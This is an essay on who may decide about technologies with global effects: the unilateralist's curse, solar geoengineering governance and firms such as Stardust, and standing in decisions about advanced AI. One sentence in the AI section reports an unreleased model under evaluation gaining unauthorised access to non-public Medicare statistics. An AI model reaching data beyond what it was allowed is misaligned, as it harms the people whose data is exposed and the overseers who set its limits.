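Even if a poll found that most people accepted the company's release, the bookkeeper abroad could still say that the company had no business deciding on it alone. She would be objecting to unilateral deployment, which means putting a technology into use on one's own authority when its effects reach people who had no say. Her objection may contain any of four complaints:

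- The company may be mistaken about what the product will do.
- Outsiders bear risks that they did not accept.
- Outsiders come under the company's power.
- Outsiders had no say.

These often occur together, which makes it easy to assume that an answer to one of them answers them all.

### Four complaints that can come apart

Voters can misjudge a technology just as managers can. The product could therefore be a disaster even if everyone in the world argued freely about the release, voted for it and accepted its risks, and the company then gave the design away and kept no control over it.

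If instead 60 per cent voted for the release and 40 per cent against, and the majority were right that the benefits were worth the risks, nobody would have made a mistake and everybody would have had a say. But the 40 per cent would bear a risk they had refused.

A deployment can also be wrong solely because of the power it gives the company. Everyone might agree to a product that works perfectly but that the company can switch off in any country it likes. Ten years later, every shop depends on the product, and governments hesitate to tax the company. Pettit would call this domination even if the company never switched the product off.

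It is harder to find a case in which people's only complaint is that they had no say. Suppose a laboratory could make mosquitoes unable to carry malaria, had proof that this was safe, and released them without asking anyone. Malaria disappears, and the laboratory has no further control over the mosquitoes. Most people in the affected countries would be delighted, yet one of them might still say that foreigners should not have altered her country's wildlife without asking. Some would reply that she has no complaint, since being affected may not entitle anyone to a say, but if she does have one, it doesn't depend on anything going wrong.

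A good result does not by itself justify the company's decision. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still endangered the people he passed. Similarly, if the company knew that its product had a 5 per cent chance of causing a banking collapse, the banks' survival would not show that the risk was acceptable. Success may even strengthen the complaint about the company's power, because people come to depend on products that work.

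### When the most optimistic actor decides

When several companies can each release the technology, the danger of a mistake grows with their number. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. They imagine actors who all want what is best for everyone but judge for themselves whether an act would be good. Some will be too optimistic and others too pessimistic, and if none of them needs the others' agreement, the most optimistic one decides for everybody.

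One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin brought in a dozen or two from England, expecting them to do little harm and provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of N actors independently has a probability p of judging a harmful act to be good, the probability that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 0.1, this is 10 per cent for one actor, 41 per cent for five and 65 per cent for ten. The risk rises in this way even if the actors are unselfish and have no general bias towards acting. Condorcet's jury theorem shows how a group can be more reliable than its members when the majority decides, but when any member may act alone, the group can be less reliable,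 which is known as the unilateralist's curse.

If each of five actors also recognises a good act with probability 0.9, a great deal depends on the rule they follow:

| Rule for five actors | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a good act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Any one may act** | 41% | Almost 100% |
| **A majority must agree** | 0.9% | 99% |
| **All must agree** | 0.001% | 59% |

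Requiring everyone to agree stops nearly every harmful act, but it also blocks 41 per cent of the good ones. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic actor decides for everybody. This is another reason not to give each affected person a veto.

In their model, an actor's estimate is the act's true value plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, at least one of five actors will go ahead about 97 per cent of the time when the true value is just below zero, 58 per cent when it is −1, and less than 1 per cent when it is −3. The curse would then mostly produce mild harms. This is reassuring only if errors are small compared with the harm, which nobody can assume for a technology without precedent.

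The figures also depend on the actors erring independently. Companies that hire one another's engineers and read the same research will often make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, ten companies would be no more likely to go wrong than one, but a vote among them would not catch the mistakes.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which someone who could act alone for the common good should become less ready to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to do this. The actors could share their evidence and reasoning, although this takes time, may not end the disagreement, and is risky when the evidence itself is dangerous to spread. Alternatively, an actor could correct her own estimate by asking what the act is probably worth if everyone else has considered it and decided against it. A sensible bidder at an auction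 lowers her bid for the same reason, since the winner is often whoever overestimated most. In one version of the model, the best threshold for acting is an estimate of 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four. Finally, an actor could go along with the group's decision even if she still disagrees.

All of these could help with the complaint about mistakes without including the bookkeeper, because the group consists of those who can act. If ten companies could release the technology, they could share their test results, vote, and respect the outcome. The ten would then decide for the world together, instead of one reckless company deciding alone, so the bookkeeper would be safer but would have no more say than before.

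*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, objects that conformity has costs. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues, who admit that universal conformity might not have done more good than harm in the past, since mavericks often brought about progress that institutions tried to suppress. One of the post's examples is Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. This is a good argument against a general habit of deference, but the curse concerns actors who share an aim. Tubman was helping people who wanted to escape, and the slaveholders who opposed her were not making an honest error about the common good. One reader of the post suggests "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would protect dissent while limiting what a dissenter may do to everyone else.

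### Is it an act of aggression?

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 post on the same forum, combines the complaints about risk, power and having no say. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can do. The argument has three steps:

1. Building AGI probably carries a significant risk of killing everyone, and most of the people who would die never agreed to the bet.
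2. Even if the AGI does exactly what its creator wants, it would give the creator's values enormous power over people who do not share them.
3. Many people, institutions and states, perhaps including some with nuclear weapons, might therefore use extreme measures to prevent it.

The author concludes that people should build specialised tools instead of AGI.

To show that a good result is not enough, the author imagines a stranger who drags a short-sighted person into an alley, drugs her and corrects her eyesight with laser surgery. Even if the operation goes perfectly, the stranger has taken away her ability to choose for herself. The example is convincing, but it relies on her right to decide what happens to her own eyes, which hardly anyone disputes. The bookkeeper has no such right over what other people pay to have their accounts kept, but she does have one over her own life, so the analogy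 works much better for a risk of death than for the loss of a trade.

The author also imagines someone about to press a button that will deploy a friendly AGI. All eight billion people file past first, and each may shoot the person to prevent it. The author guesses that the person would be dead before a hundred people had passed. This may well be true, but the test gives everyone a veto, and hardly any change that reaches billions of people could pass it. The printing press would probably have failed. People's readiness to use force against someone also doesn't show that the person has committed aggression, since people have used force against the printers of heretical books.

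A reader commented that the basic argument applies equally to industrialisation. The reader values a liberal society in which people may build and sell technologies as long as they obey the law, and credits technological progress with much of the improvement in human life. The reader also warns that if new technology counted as aggression because it might make its owner powerful, almost anything could become a pretext for war. But the reader favours developing AGI more slowly, because laws and institutions adjust slowly and a country with a large lead might later commit real aggression. The post's author answered that AGI differs importantly from earlier technology because an army with guns still depends on soldiers who can mutiny, whereas an army of obedient machines does not.

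The reply is right that affecting people without their consent is too common to count as aggression by itself. But its appeal to the law is weaker when a technology crosses borders, because the bookkeeper had no part in making the law the company obeys.

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI for three years, argues that decisions that risk disaster require more than legality but less than unanimity. His first principle is to seek "as broad and legitimate authority" for them as circumstances allow. At a minimum, he wants people without a conflict of interest to be involved. He distrusts even those who have spent years making a system safe, because they find it hard to think critically about how it could go wrong. When the whole world faces the risk, he wants people in other countries to take part, and ideally the public too, since governments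 may not represent people who haven't had a chance to debate the issue.

The phrase about circumstances could excuse almost anything, so Saunders tries to limit it. Fear that enemies will learn a secret should count only if decision-makers have intelligence of a specific threat, and they can consult people about hypothetical cases without revealing what they have built. A broad public may also be badly informed. A few independent experts with full access to the company's tests might find more errors than a million voters would. That is a good reason to involve experts, but involving them would not give the bookkeeper a say.

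### What the company could say in its defence

Inventors have always changed other people's lives without asking them, and even the aggression post accepts that nobody can hold a worldwide referendum on every invention. This precedent justifies a release when people can decline the new product or adapt to it, when their own governments can regulate it, and when they could recover from the worst outcome. The inventor is then not really deciding alone, because millions of buyers and many legislatures also take part. The precedent doesn't justify a release that changes everybody's security or carries a small chance of catastrophe, since no buyer can decline those effects. The internet is somewhere in between. The post observes that people could live without it in 1990 but would have had trouble finding a job or a home without it in 2023, though they had three decades in which to object and pass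 laws. The good record of past inventions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if one had destroyed the world, nobody would be alive to cite it.

The company may also argue that it owed nobody else a say because the release was within its rights, just as the choice among Nozick's suitors was within the woman's. This defence succeeds when the owner does to outsiders only what those rights permit, such as winning their customers by charging less. But owning something rarely includes a right to endanger other people with it. A man who owns a rifle may not fire it over his neighbour's garden, even if he is an excellent shot. So the defence may justify much of the bookkeeper's loss, but not a risk to her life. It also doesn't address the complaint about mistakes, since people can have a right to decide and still decide badly.

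Waiting harms people too. Suppose a technology would save 100,000 lives a year, and a consultation would delay it by six months, during which 50,000 people would die who could have been saved. If the technology might also kill 50 million people, the consultation would save lives on balance only if it lowered that risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. The harm of waiting justifies skipping consultation when that harm is great and people would learn little from more time. Lost profits are a much weaker reason to hurry. As the reader who defended lawful innovation points out, a company can earn a lot by moving faster than its competitors even if the world gets the technology only a few months sooner.

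A small expected net benefit may not justify imposing a serious risk on others. Saunders wants overwhelming evidence of net benefit first, and suggests that benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, but benefits ten times as large might be. The harm of waiting is also a strange reason to leave people out of the decision, because patients who will die without the technology are among those it affects and could ask for its release themselves.

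A company may defend releasing a technology by arguing that holding back is pointless if a rival will release it anyway. The unilateralist's curse partly supports this defence. When one of ten actors promises never to act, the chance that somebody wrongly goes ahead falls only from 65 to 61 per cent. But if all ten follow a majority vote, it falls to about 1 in 7,000, provided that their errors are independent. The defence is therefore stronger for a company that has nobody to coordinate with than for one that has turned down an agreement.

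Saunders thinks that anyone who joins a race should find out how close the rival is, compare the harm of losing with the harm of racing, seriously try to negotiate, and plan when to stop. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who started Britain's atomic bomb project because he feared a German bomb, and later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. A company's defence that it had to beat a rival succeeds if the rival is close and would do worse, and if going first would prevent the rival's release or make it safer. Otherwise the company may only add a second danger. Even a successful defence shows only that the company is preferable to its rival, so it does little to reassure someone who wanted neither of them to have such power.

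In an emergency, there may be no time to consult anyone. When the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm in 1983, he had minutes to decide and could not have asked the millions of people at risk. An emergency excuses acting alone when the danger is imminent, the actor did not create it, and the act goes no further than necessary. The company would rarely meet these conditions, because it spent years developing its product and could have asked people beforehand what it should do in a crisis. Anyone who does act alone should explain the decision afterwards and give up any special powers, so that emergency authority does not become permanent.

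### Staff debate and a way back

The company's six weeks of free argument probably make a mistake less likely. If such debates halved each company's chance of misjudging a harmful release, from 10 to 5 per cent, the chance that at least one of ten companies made that mistake would fall from 65 to 40 per cent. But halving is a generous guess when colleagues share many assumptions and their managers make the final decision. Saunders recalls that he and several colleagues won a commitment from OpenAI not to release its riskiest systems without reducing the danger, but that the chief executive still had the main say on whether a system was safe enough.

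Staff debate does less to address the other complaints. It may lead to safeguards that lower the risk to outsiders, but the outsiders still have not accepted the risk that remains. It may restrain the managers, but only as far as the employees wish, and it gives the bookkeeper no say, as in the version of the release in which only employees could object. In one respect it can even make the wrong worse, because managers who read that the product could ruin millions of people and wrote a careful answer before going ahead cannot plead ignorance, as they might have if they had never heard an objection.

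A release that the company can undo is less dangerous than one it can't. Nobody could recall the design of the hydrogen bomb after *The Progressive*, an American magazine, published it in the late 1970s, whereas a company can shut down an online service in an afternoon. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that a milder form of the curse still affects reversible acts. The harm may happen before anyone notices, undoing it uses up resources, and actors who disagree may keep reversing each other's work. Withdrawing a product also may not restore what people had before. If the company took its product back after three years, the bookkeeper might already have sold her practice, and no one would have trained to replace her.

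It also matters who can reverse the release. If only the company can withdraw the product, every shop that relies on it has to worry about losing it, so being able to withdraw it makes mistakes less dangerous but also gives the company more power. If an independent body could order a withdrawal when bookkeepers or their governments proved serious harm, outsiders would gain some say after the release, when they would have evidence that nobody had beforehand. The company could also try the product for a year in one country whose people had agreed to it. This would reduce all four complaints, but it could not reveal effects that appear only when the whole world uses the product.

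## Who should decide whether to cool the planet?

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. In the most discussed version, aircraft would release tiny particles about 20 kilometres up, in the stratosphere, to scatter some sunlight back into space. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo briefly cooled the Earth in much the same way in 1991. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (Waxman, Spector and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work for a company developing such particles, estimates that reflecting about 1 per cent of sunlight would offset the warming from all the greenhouse gases added since 1850. Winds would spread the particles far beyond the country that released them, so nobody could try the method in one country first, and no country could opt out. The particles would stay up for about a year, and aircraft would have to keep replacing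 them for decades.

The effects would also be uneven. Reflecting sunlight leaves the carbon dioxide in the air, so it could bring temperatures closer to those of the past without restoring the old climate. Models are poor at predicting how rainfall would change in each region. One country might escape deadly heat while another lost part of its monsoon. Waxman and colleagues add that natural swings in regional climate could hide the particles' effect for years or decades. A farmer whose rains failed might never learn whether the programme was to blame, so she would find it very hard to claim compensation.

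But refusing to cool the planet would also affect everyone, and would be worst for people already losing land or crops to warming.

### Could such a programme be democratic?

In 2013, Bronislaw Szerszynski and four colleagues argued that solar geoengineering would fit badly with liberal democracy. They expected its uneven and uncertain effects to cause conflicts within existing institutions. They also thought that managing the planet's sunlight would require autocratic government, that the reasons for doing it would keep changing, and that economic interests would come to shape it.

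Joshua Horton and six colleagues replied in 2018 that technologies have no built-in politics. They thought democratic institutions were resilient enough to cope, and that a programme need not give experts too much power or promote authoritarian rule. They also denied that people have a basic democratic right to opt out of collective decisions. But they did not claim that solar geoengineering was likely to be democratic in practice.

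Horton and colleagues are right that people often can't opt out of democratic decisions, but this is much easier to accept for someone who has a vote, and no worldwide electorate exists. A Swede who can't opt out of Sweden's army can still vote against the government that commands it, whereas a farmer in Chad could not vote out a foreign government that controlled the particles cooling the planet.

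The prediction of autocracy seems too strong, since countries already coordinate air traffic and radio frequencies without a world dictator. But those systems serve aims that nearly everyone shares. Waxman and colleagues concede that even if scientists knew exactly what each pattern of cooling would do, somebody would still have to decide which harms mattered most. A tropical country worried about its monsoon and an Arctic one worried about thawing ground might want different patterns, and they could not settle that disagreement by measurement.

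A long programme would also limit what later voters could do. If the flights stopped abruptly, the warming they had masked would return within one to three years. A government elected in the programme's fortieth year could therefore end it safely only by phasing it out gradually. This is a serious constraint on democracy, although people who inherit a hotter planet can't quickly reverse the decision that led to it either.

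### Could one country do it alone?

Spector, Kislev and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Composite sub-micron solid particles* that reflecting about 1 per cent of sunlight would take 10 million tonnes of particles a year and about 500 aircraft. They aim to make the particles for a few dollars a kilogram and deliver them for about the same. At three dollars a kilogram for production and three for delivery, the programme would cost $60 billion a year. A great power such as the United States or China could pay that, but it is roughly 200 times the annual economic output of the Marshall Islands.

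Horton argued that even a country that could afford to act alone would have good reason not to, because solar geoengineering follows a "logic of multilateralism". Other powers could impose sanctions on the country, threaten its aircraft or try to counteract the cooling. Two countries that cooled the planet separately could easily cool it too much. A cooling programme also has to run for decades, so a country that wants it to last needs partners. In *From Particles to Policy*, Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026) quote Horton and agree that acting alone is technically conceivable but unlikely to last politically. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's similar finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

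This is a good argument against expecting one country to run the climate for fifty years, but a weaker one against expecting a two-year programme that starts a war. After decades of cooling, forcing the flights to stop would cause rapid warming, so opponents might tolerate a programme they would have blocked at the start. Lazard (2026) warns in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly seem to be pursuing these technologies for strategic advantage, while the rules lag behind.

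Multilateral deployment would not necessarily be legitimate either. If twenty rich countries agreed on a programme, they would reduce the danger that the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, but the farmer in Chad would have no more say than before.

### A balloon over Sweden

The best-known dispute over who should be consulted concerned SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment. Harvard researchers designed it to release up to two kilograms of mineral dust, such as calcium carbonate, from a balloon about 20 kilometres up, then fly the balloon back through the dust to measure how the dust behaved. Two kilograms is one five-billionth of the 10 million tonnes that a full programme might use in a year. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would only have tested the equipment, without releasing any dust.

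In February 2021, the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of northern Europe, and Swedish environmental groups objected that the researchers had arranged the flight without talking to the Saami or the Swedish government. Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that the Saami also thought the plan violated their philosophy towards the Earth and would do nothing about the root causes of climate change. The project's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden. The flight never took place, and Harvard announced in 2024 that it would not proceed with the experiment, after what Young (2026) describes in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* as years of controversy over governance and consent.

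This process was impressively open to dissent. People outside the university objected, a committee took the objection seriously, and the plan changed. It is less clear whether the objectors were entitled to that much influence, because the flight would not have affected anyone's climate. If only the physical effects of a decision count, only the people of Kiruna had a claim, which was to know that the balloon was safe.

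The Saami objected mainly to what the experiment might lead to. Research can make deployment more likely by training specialists, attracting money and making a distant idea look practical. If a test raised the chance of full deployment from 10 to 11 per cent, everyone on Earth would have a stake in the test equal to a hundredth of their stake in deployment itself. The most important question is how a full programme would change the climate. According to Waxman and colleagues, small tests cannot answer it, though they can reveal a good deal about the dangers to health and atmospheric chemistry.

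However, the same reasoning would give the whole world a say in every computer model of solar geoengineering. A test might also reveal a fault and make deployment less likely. Stopping research affects people too. A Marshall Islander could complain that the Saami had helped deny her country knowledge it might badly need, and that nobody had asked her either.

The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, a non-profit that works to bring marginalised countries into the debate, supports small, well-governed experiments that have scientific merit and no effect on the climate. It opposes larger outdoor experiments until there is an adequate scientific basis for them, and it wants a moratorium on full deployment. This position seems broadly right. People whom only deployment would affect have a reasonable claim to help set the aims and limits of research, but not to veto each experimental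 flight. Local people should be consulted about the flight.

SCoPEx may have been easy to stop partly because it was so open. The Saami Council, for example, could write to its advisory committee. Make Sunsets, a two-person American firm, sends up balloons that each carry about a kilogram of sulphur dioxide, and sells "cooling credits" for them. Legal Planet's *Should Private Firms Be Involved in Cooling the Planet?* calls it ironic that opponents have been most effective against publicly accountable research, because denying public programmes money left room for private investors.

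### A company that wants governments as customers

The most prominent company to attract such investors is Stardust, the American-Israeli firm that employs Waxman, Spector and most of their co-authors. Three Israeli physicists founded it in 2023. Meyer (2025) reported that it had raised $60 million in October 2025, bringing its total to $75 million. Stardust is developing its own particle and ways to disperse and monitor it, and hopes to sell the system to governments.

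Stardust kept its particle secret for its first three years, and scientists who wanted to study it had to sign non-disclosure agreements. In April 2026 the company published a voluntary code of conduct and the safety proposal by Waxman and colleagues. It said in the accompanying email that it wanted the public and scientists to "hold us accountable" (Stardust, 2026). Six weeks later it disclosed that the particles were spheres of amorphous silica half a thousandth of a millimetre across (Hiar, 2026, *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*). A second design adds a core of calcium carbonate. The company is seeking patents.

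Critics objected that a firm cannot make itself legitimate by writing its own rules. *The Danger of Performed Governance in SRM*, by the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, points out that the code has no independent verification, that the public had no part in writing it, and that Stardust published it after the research had begun. The Alliance fears that people will stop asking who should write the rules and ask only whether the company is following its own. Its director, Shuchi Talati, told Hiar that Stardust could not define safety for itself and then certify that it had met the definition. In SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*, Marianna Linz, a stratospheric physicist, said the company was violating its own commitment to transparency because it had not yet shared its research.

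The disclosure in May partly met Linz's complaint and drew useful criticism within days, which SRM360 collected in *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*. David Keith, who has worked on solar geoengineering for decades, liked the research on particle coatings but thought the dispersal method was still a few orders of magnitude short of what deployment would need. Ali Akherati, an aerosol scientist, noted that Stardust had made its chemical measurements at room temperature. He warned that sulphuric acid in the stratosphere would condense on the particles and give them much the same surface as the sulphates they are meant to replace. Three years of secrecy had delayed these objections. Anyone can now raise them, but no independent body can require Stardust to act on them.

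Stardust replies that it isn't claiming a right to decide. Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, says its purpose is to give governments what they need to decide "whether, when, and how" to use the technology. Waxman and colleagues say that governments are responsible for regulation, and Yahav and colleagues call deployment premature. Kushnir repeated in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (December 2026) that the world had not decided whether to use it. This is a fair reply to anyone who accuses the company of planning to cool the Earth on its own authority, because a company can develop a technology without having any right to decide how it is used.

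But much depends on which governments decide. Meyer reported that Stardust would wait until "global governments" authorised deployment, while Hiar (2026), in *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*, reported that the company's leaders would allow deployment only if "a national government" judged it safe and necessary. If one government is enough, nearly everyone else is left out of the decision. Yahav and colleagues expect many states to authorise and oversee any lasting programme together, but this prediction is not a commitment to refuse a single buyer. The law might not stop the company either. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, notes that the United States has no statute written for solar geoengineering.

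Stardust can also influence the decision without making it. Its 2023 presentation to investors described full global deployment as early as 2035, with revenue of about $1.5 billion a year. The company says this no longer reflects its thinking, but it still has much more to gain if governments approve deployment. Legal Planet accepts that private firms could help carry out a programme chosen by legitimate public bodies, just as they build highways. It objects to letting them shape the choice, as if highway builders could decide how many highways a country needs. Drug companies have a similar interest in their own products, but regulators decide whether those products can be sold.

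Some of Stardust's work could still help people who have no say. Yahav and colleagues propose that states agree on how much sunlight the particles may reflect, and that each batch carry a chemical signature. Any country with the right instruments could then check whether a programme had exceeded its limit, and samples of the particles would show who was responsible. A small country could prove that a powerful one had broken an agreement, but it would still need a way to influence the agreement's terms.

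### May the most threatened go ahead?

The danger discussed so far is that powerful actors will cool the planet without asking weaker ones. In *Who May Geoengineer II*, the philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith asks whether some of the weak may act without everyone's agreement. He thinks a legitimate global body would ideally decide, but doubts that rivalry between states will allow one to develop. Without one, he argues, people who suffer serious climate injustice may have a "revolutionary" permission to use solar geoengineering. Whoever acts must represent the victims, legitimately speak for them, and bear little responsibility for climate injustice. The attempt must also succeed in reducing the injustice.

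Smith's example is the Marshall Islands, a low-lying country that has contributed almost nothing to global warming. It has about as strong a claim as any country to cool the planet, but almost no ability to do it. The countries that grew rich by burning fossil fuels have the ability but the weakest claim. Smith expects them to favour their own interests even if they mean well. They might release the particles where it was legally and politically safest for them rather than where it would help vulnerable people most. They might also use cooling as a cheap substitute for cutting emissions or paying for adaptation.

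Smith considers two ways to close this gap. Richer countries could help threatened ones build their own scientific capacity, which would be useful even if they decided against cooling. But very small countries could never support the engineering, and if only a few threatened countries acquired the capacity, others might disagree with how they used it. Alternatively, threatened countries could delegate the work, as Estonia relies on NATO for much of its defence. But Smith doubts that the Marshall Islands could control the European Union or SpaceX. He suggests independent audits, releasing money in stages, and a coalition of threatened countries that could bargain together. He would be especially wary of delegating to a private firm unless those countries owned part of it.

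Smith's argument explains why a threatened people need not wait for unanimous consent, since requiring it would let any country condemn them to further losses. But the comparison with revolution is weak because revolutionaries fight mainly against their oppressors, whereas the particles would also affect innocent people. Suppose the particles saved the Marshall Islands but weakened the rains in Niger, which has also done little to cause global warming. The Marshallese could hardly claim to speak for Niger's farmers. Smith's requirement of success might rule out such a case, but nobody can be sure of success beforehand, and afterwards it may be impossible to tell whether the particles caused the drought. The argument is therefore more persuasive for a broad coalition of threatened countries than for any one of them.

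### Does causing a harm reduce a party's say?

On Smith's view, responsibility matters to who may deploy. Responsibility might also matter to who may refuse, and Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) discuss overriding major emitters that refuse. Suppose a coalition of threatened countries wants to cool the planet, and the largest emitters object that nobody may alter their climate without their consent. The coalition could answer that the emitters have been altering everyone else's climate for more than a century.

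There is a strong argument against letting emitters veto cooling. If a factory poisons a river and its owner refuses to stop, he can't reasonably forbid the people downstream to install filters, because he would then benefit from his own wrong. But filters don't harm the owner, while particles released to cool the planet could change the weather over an emitter's own territory. An emitter that refuses to stop therefore loses its right to block cooling, but others still may not harm it if they could easily avoid doing so.

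The all-affected principle does not support reducing an emitter's say. Someone in Texas has as much at stake in a failed harvest whether or not her country caused the warming. Giving her less say requires a further principle, such as that wrongdoers forfeit some of their claims. That principle is plausible for a person who knowingly does wrong, but much less plausible for a whole population, which includes children and people too poor to have emitted much. Countries would also disagree about which measure of emissions to use. China now emits the most each year, the United States has emitted the most in total, and some small oil producers emit the most per person.

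The result could depend on how far the main emitters' say is reduced. Suppose they make up 40 per cent of the world's people and all oppose cooling, while another 35 per cent of the world's people support it and the remaining 25 per cent oppose it.

| Weight of the emitters' votes | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full** | 35 | 65 | Fails |
| **Half** | 35 | 45 | Fails |
| **None** | 35 | 25 | Passes |

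Whoever assessed the blame would then control the outcome. Threatened countries would have as much reason to exaggerate the emitters' blame as the emitters would have to deny it.

Emitters' responsibility for warming is a better reason to give them extra duties than to take away their votes. They could have to pay for sea walls, cut emissions faster and compensate people for the harm they have already done. If they met those duties, they could object to cooling on much the same terms as anyone else. If they refused both to cut emissions and to pay for protection, they would lose any claim to block cooling as the remaining option. They should still be heard on how to carry it out, because the particles would affect them too.

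## Who should have standing in decisions about advanced AI?

A company that builds advanced AI has to decide whether to pursue a new capability, whether to release the resulting system, what rules the system should follow, and how to share the gains and risks. These decisions affect different people, so someone may have a good claim to standing (a recognised right to be heard, vote or object) in one decision and hardly any claim in another.

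### Four decisions

If building a capability might end in catastrophe, a company's decision to pursue it affects everyone, even while nobody outside the company can use the system. Even testing can affect outsiders. In June 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating gained unauthorised access to non-public statistics at Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

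Releasing an AI system affects its users, people who compete with it, and people whom users harm with it. Who has a stake in a rule depends on the rule. How a chatbot words its medical advice matters mostly to the people who ask for it, but whether it may try to sway voters matters to everyone the winner governs. How the gains and risks are shared may matter most to people who never use the product, such as a bookkeeper abroad who loses her livelihood.

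People who call for "democratising AI" often treat these decisions as one. *4 ways to think about democratizing AI*, a post on LessWrong, summarises the researcher Elizabeth Seger's distinction between democratising AI's use, development, benefits and governance. A free subscription would let the bookkeeper use the AI, and a share of the profits would give her some of the benefits, but she would still have no say in the next release. The website New Global Politics similarly argues that democracy involves much more than access, because people also value a fair and equal procedure for deciding public matters.

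### Should a few companies decide whether to build general AI?

In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would profoundly affect everyone and that it isn't inevitable, since societies have held back other technologies, such as human cloning. A few people at a few companies are now deciding whether to build it, which Lazar and Pascal call "self-evidently undemocratic". They think public debate has concentrated on how to make AGI safe and neglected whether people want it at all.

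Democracies let companies make many decisions with large effects, and a legislature that leaves a technology legal has arguably permitted it, so "self-evidently" is too strong. Lazar and Pascal would answer that people are making this choice by default. That fairly describes a legislature that has never debated the matter, but not one that has debated it and decided to let companies go ahead.

Lazar and Pascal's better argument concerns what happens if AGI works. If a system were better than most people at designing and enforcing rules, clubs, employers and governments would be tempted to let it do so. They might then let it choose which problems to work on, and eventually let it set their priorities. This could happen without anyone losing control of the system. Keeping a human formally in charge might not help much, since Lazar and Pascal cite decades of research on automation suggesting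 that people who rely on a machine are bad at stepping in when it matters. Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, also conclude that handing certain decisions to AI systems would reduce political legitimacy.

If building a technology could take away people's say in later decisions, they have a special reason to want a say in whether anyone builds it. That loss is not certain, because people might decide to keep governing themselves.

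Lazar and Pascal also distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that invites the public's views still chooses the questions, and investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars will influence that choice. Lazar and Pascal therefore want public oversight and a well-funded public alternative to private AI research, but both would probably answer to the voters of one country. If Americans voted to build AGI, that would meet much of Lazar and Pascal's objection, but the bookkeeper would still have had no say.

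In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Stockholm University political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal reason that AI affects everyone, so its development and deployment should arguably be under democratic control. They ask what people should control democratically, who should have a say, and how, and they think the answers depend on why one values democracy. This caution is sensible, because it takes further argument to show that people affected by AI should have a say in it.

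Erman and Furendal answer the "who" question most clearly in an earlier comment, *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*. They argue that those affected by AI should together set the goals of AI governance, not merely judge whether someone else's rules produce good results. Tech companies cannot do this for them because nobody has authorised the companies to decide on anyone's behalf. Such authority can come directly, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament, or by delegation, as when elected governments appoint members of the European Commission. The Red Cross has a delegated role in monitoring the laws of war under the Geneva Conventions.

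Companies can still be what Erman and Furendal call "agents of democracy" by becoming more transparent and accountable. That would make them more open to dissent, but it would not give them anyone's permission to make decisions about advanced AI.

*Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (Erman and Furendal, 2026) warns that powerful states and companies could entrench global hierarchies, and argues that legitimate governance needs both robust law and inclusive structures. The European Union's AI Act shows how law can help, by requiring companies anywhere in the world that offer the most capable models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks. Europeans have an indirect say in these duties through the people they elect. People elsewhere, such as a farmer in Chad, may also be safer because of the Act but had no part in making it.

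### Do elected governments already represent the affected?

Anyone who wants to give the public more power over AI has to explain why elections are not enough. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that the proposal meets no real demand for legitimation, duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, is morally short-sighted, and is the wrong response to the injustices that inspired it.

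The objection about resources is strong. If a hundred companies each put fifty decisions a year to one-day panels of 1,000 people, the panels would take five million days of people's time. People with secure jobs and no small children could spare those days most easily. The charge of short-sightedness also has some merit. A panel that spent a weekend on the software a government uses to assess welfare claims might never ask whether the benefit was too low.

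Whether his objection about legitimation holds depends on the decision. A company that exposes everyone to a risk of catastrophe has to justify that to the public, whether or not the technology is AI, but a company that uses AI to sort its own invoices does not have to justify that use.

Himmelreich would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead. For example, a regulator might have the power to refuse a release and a duty to hear objections and publish its reasons. People would get an indirect say without having to attend anything. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that eight arguments common among sceptics seem plausible at first but are misconceptions. They and Himmelreich may disagree less than their titles suggest, because he says the question is how to democratise AI, not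 whether to.

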